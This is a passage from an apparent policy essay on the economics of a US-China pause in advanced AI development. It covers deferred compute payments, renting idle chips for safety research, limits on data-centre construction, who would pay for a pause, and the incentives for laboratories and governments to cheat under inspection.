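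Several financial terms could make a pause less one-sided. A stated end date would help borrowers most. Governments that are not sure how long they need could set a 12-month pause and allow one extension of the same length. A lender would then know that a borrower needed enough money to last 24 months.

Deferring computing payments would help the laboratories, but only if everyone they owe could wait for the money. Suppose a laboratory owes a neocloud $10 billion this year, and the neocloud needs $7 billion of that for its own lenders and running costs. If the laboratory postpones half its payment, the neocloud will be $2 billion short, and its lenders will have to wait for at least that much. They might agree to wait, since they could lose more in a bankruptcy. At 8% interest, the laboratory would owe $5.8 billion two years later for the $5 billion it postponed.

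Governments could also rent idle chips for safety research. This would bring in money for data-centre owners and keep engineers in practice at running large jobs. The American nuclear test organisation lost that kind of practice between 1958 and 1961. Retraining an old model to study how it develops bad behaviour, for example, would need many of the same skills as training a new one. The chips could also train a forbidden model, so inspectors would need to see what was running on them.

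Limits on state-funded data centre construction would address the five-year case, in which China catches up by building while American companies stop. But they would be unfair to China, because private companies pay for most American data centres. The effect of a limit on all construction would depend on how the negotiators wrote it.

| Yearly limit on new data centres | US after one year | China after one year | US lead |
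|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 56 GW | 24 GW | 32 GW |
| 10% growth for each country | 61.6 GW | 26.4 GW | 35.2 GW |
| 5 GW for each country | 61 GW | 29 GW | 32 GW |

Letting each country grow its capacity by 10% would increase the American lead in gigawatts but keep the ratio between the countries the same. Letting each add five gigawatts would keep the lead the same but reduce the ratio. The United States would therefore prefer the first rule and China the second. China would also resist any limit on its chip factories, because it wants them for many purposes besides training AI.

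### Who would pay?

Without special terms, shareholders and lenders would bear most of the cost in the United States, while founders, large technology companies and local governments would bear more of it in China. Deferred payments would shift part of the American loss from the laboratories to their suppliers. Broadcom and the hyperscalers could afford that loss much better than neoclouds.

Taxpayers would probably have to pay for research on idle chips, though a levy on AI sales could cover some of it. Chinese models bring in $10.7 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in roughly ten times that, so a 5% levy would raise about $0.5 billion a year in China and about $5 billion from the two American companies. That $5 billion would rent only a small part of the capacity that a pause would leave idle, and the companies would pass some of the levy on to customers.

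Each government would presumably support only its own companies. US companies would be at a disadvantage, because the Chinese government can direct state banks to extend loans, while the US government would need Congress to approve a large rescue. Congress could remove much of that disadvantage by passing a law before a pause with a fixed budget for loan guarantees.

### Could fear of losses prevent or break an agreement?

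Washington would probably worry more about slower economic growth than about an AI lab failing. The China Finance 40 Forum team estimates that rising investment by US cloud companies will add nearly 1.3 percentage points to American growth this year. AI-related capital spending adds less than 0.4 points in China. If spending merely stopped rising in both countries, the United States would lose more than three times as much growth. A president facing an election could see that as a strong reason to refuse a pause.

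Trump's stated objections are broader than that. He opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Bessent says American laboratories need to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Better financial terms would not address either objection, but they might matter more to members of Congress who are open to a pause. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

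Beijing has less growth to lose than Washington from a pause in AI spending. But it would fear signing an agreement that locked in an American advantage, so the wording of any limit on building would be especially important.

Once a pause had begun, companies in financial trouble would be the most tempted to break it. Suppose secret training would be worth B to a laboratory if it succeeded, inspectors would catch it with probability p, and the penalty would be F. If the laboratory cares only about money, it has a reason to cheat when:

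**(1 − p) × B > p × F**

If cheating successfully would be worth $50 billion and inspectors would catch four out of five cheats, a penalty of $12.5 billion or more would cancel the expected gain. That would deter a laboratory with $100 billion in the bank, but one with $3 billion left could lose at most $3 billion, so cheating would still look attractive. Prison sentences for executives would help, because they would deter people even at a nearly bankrupt company.

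A government can cheat too, by hiding a laboratory's training or deciding not to punish the laboratory. It would be more likely to do so if it believed its own industry was collapsing while the other side's was not. Deferred payments and paid research would therefore help deter cheating as well as protect investors, because companies on both sides would have something to lose if they broke the agreement.
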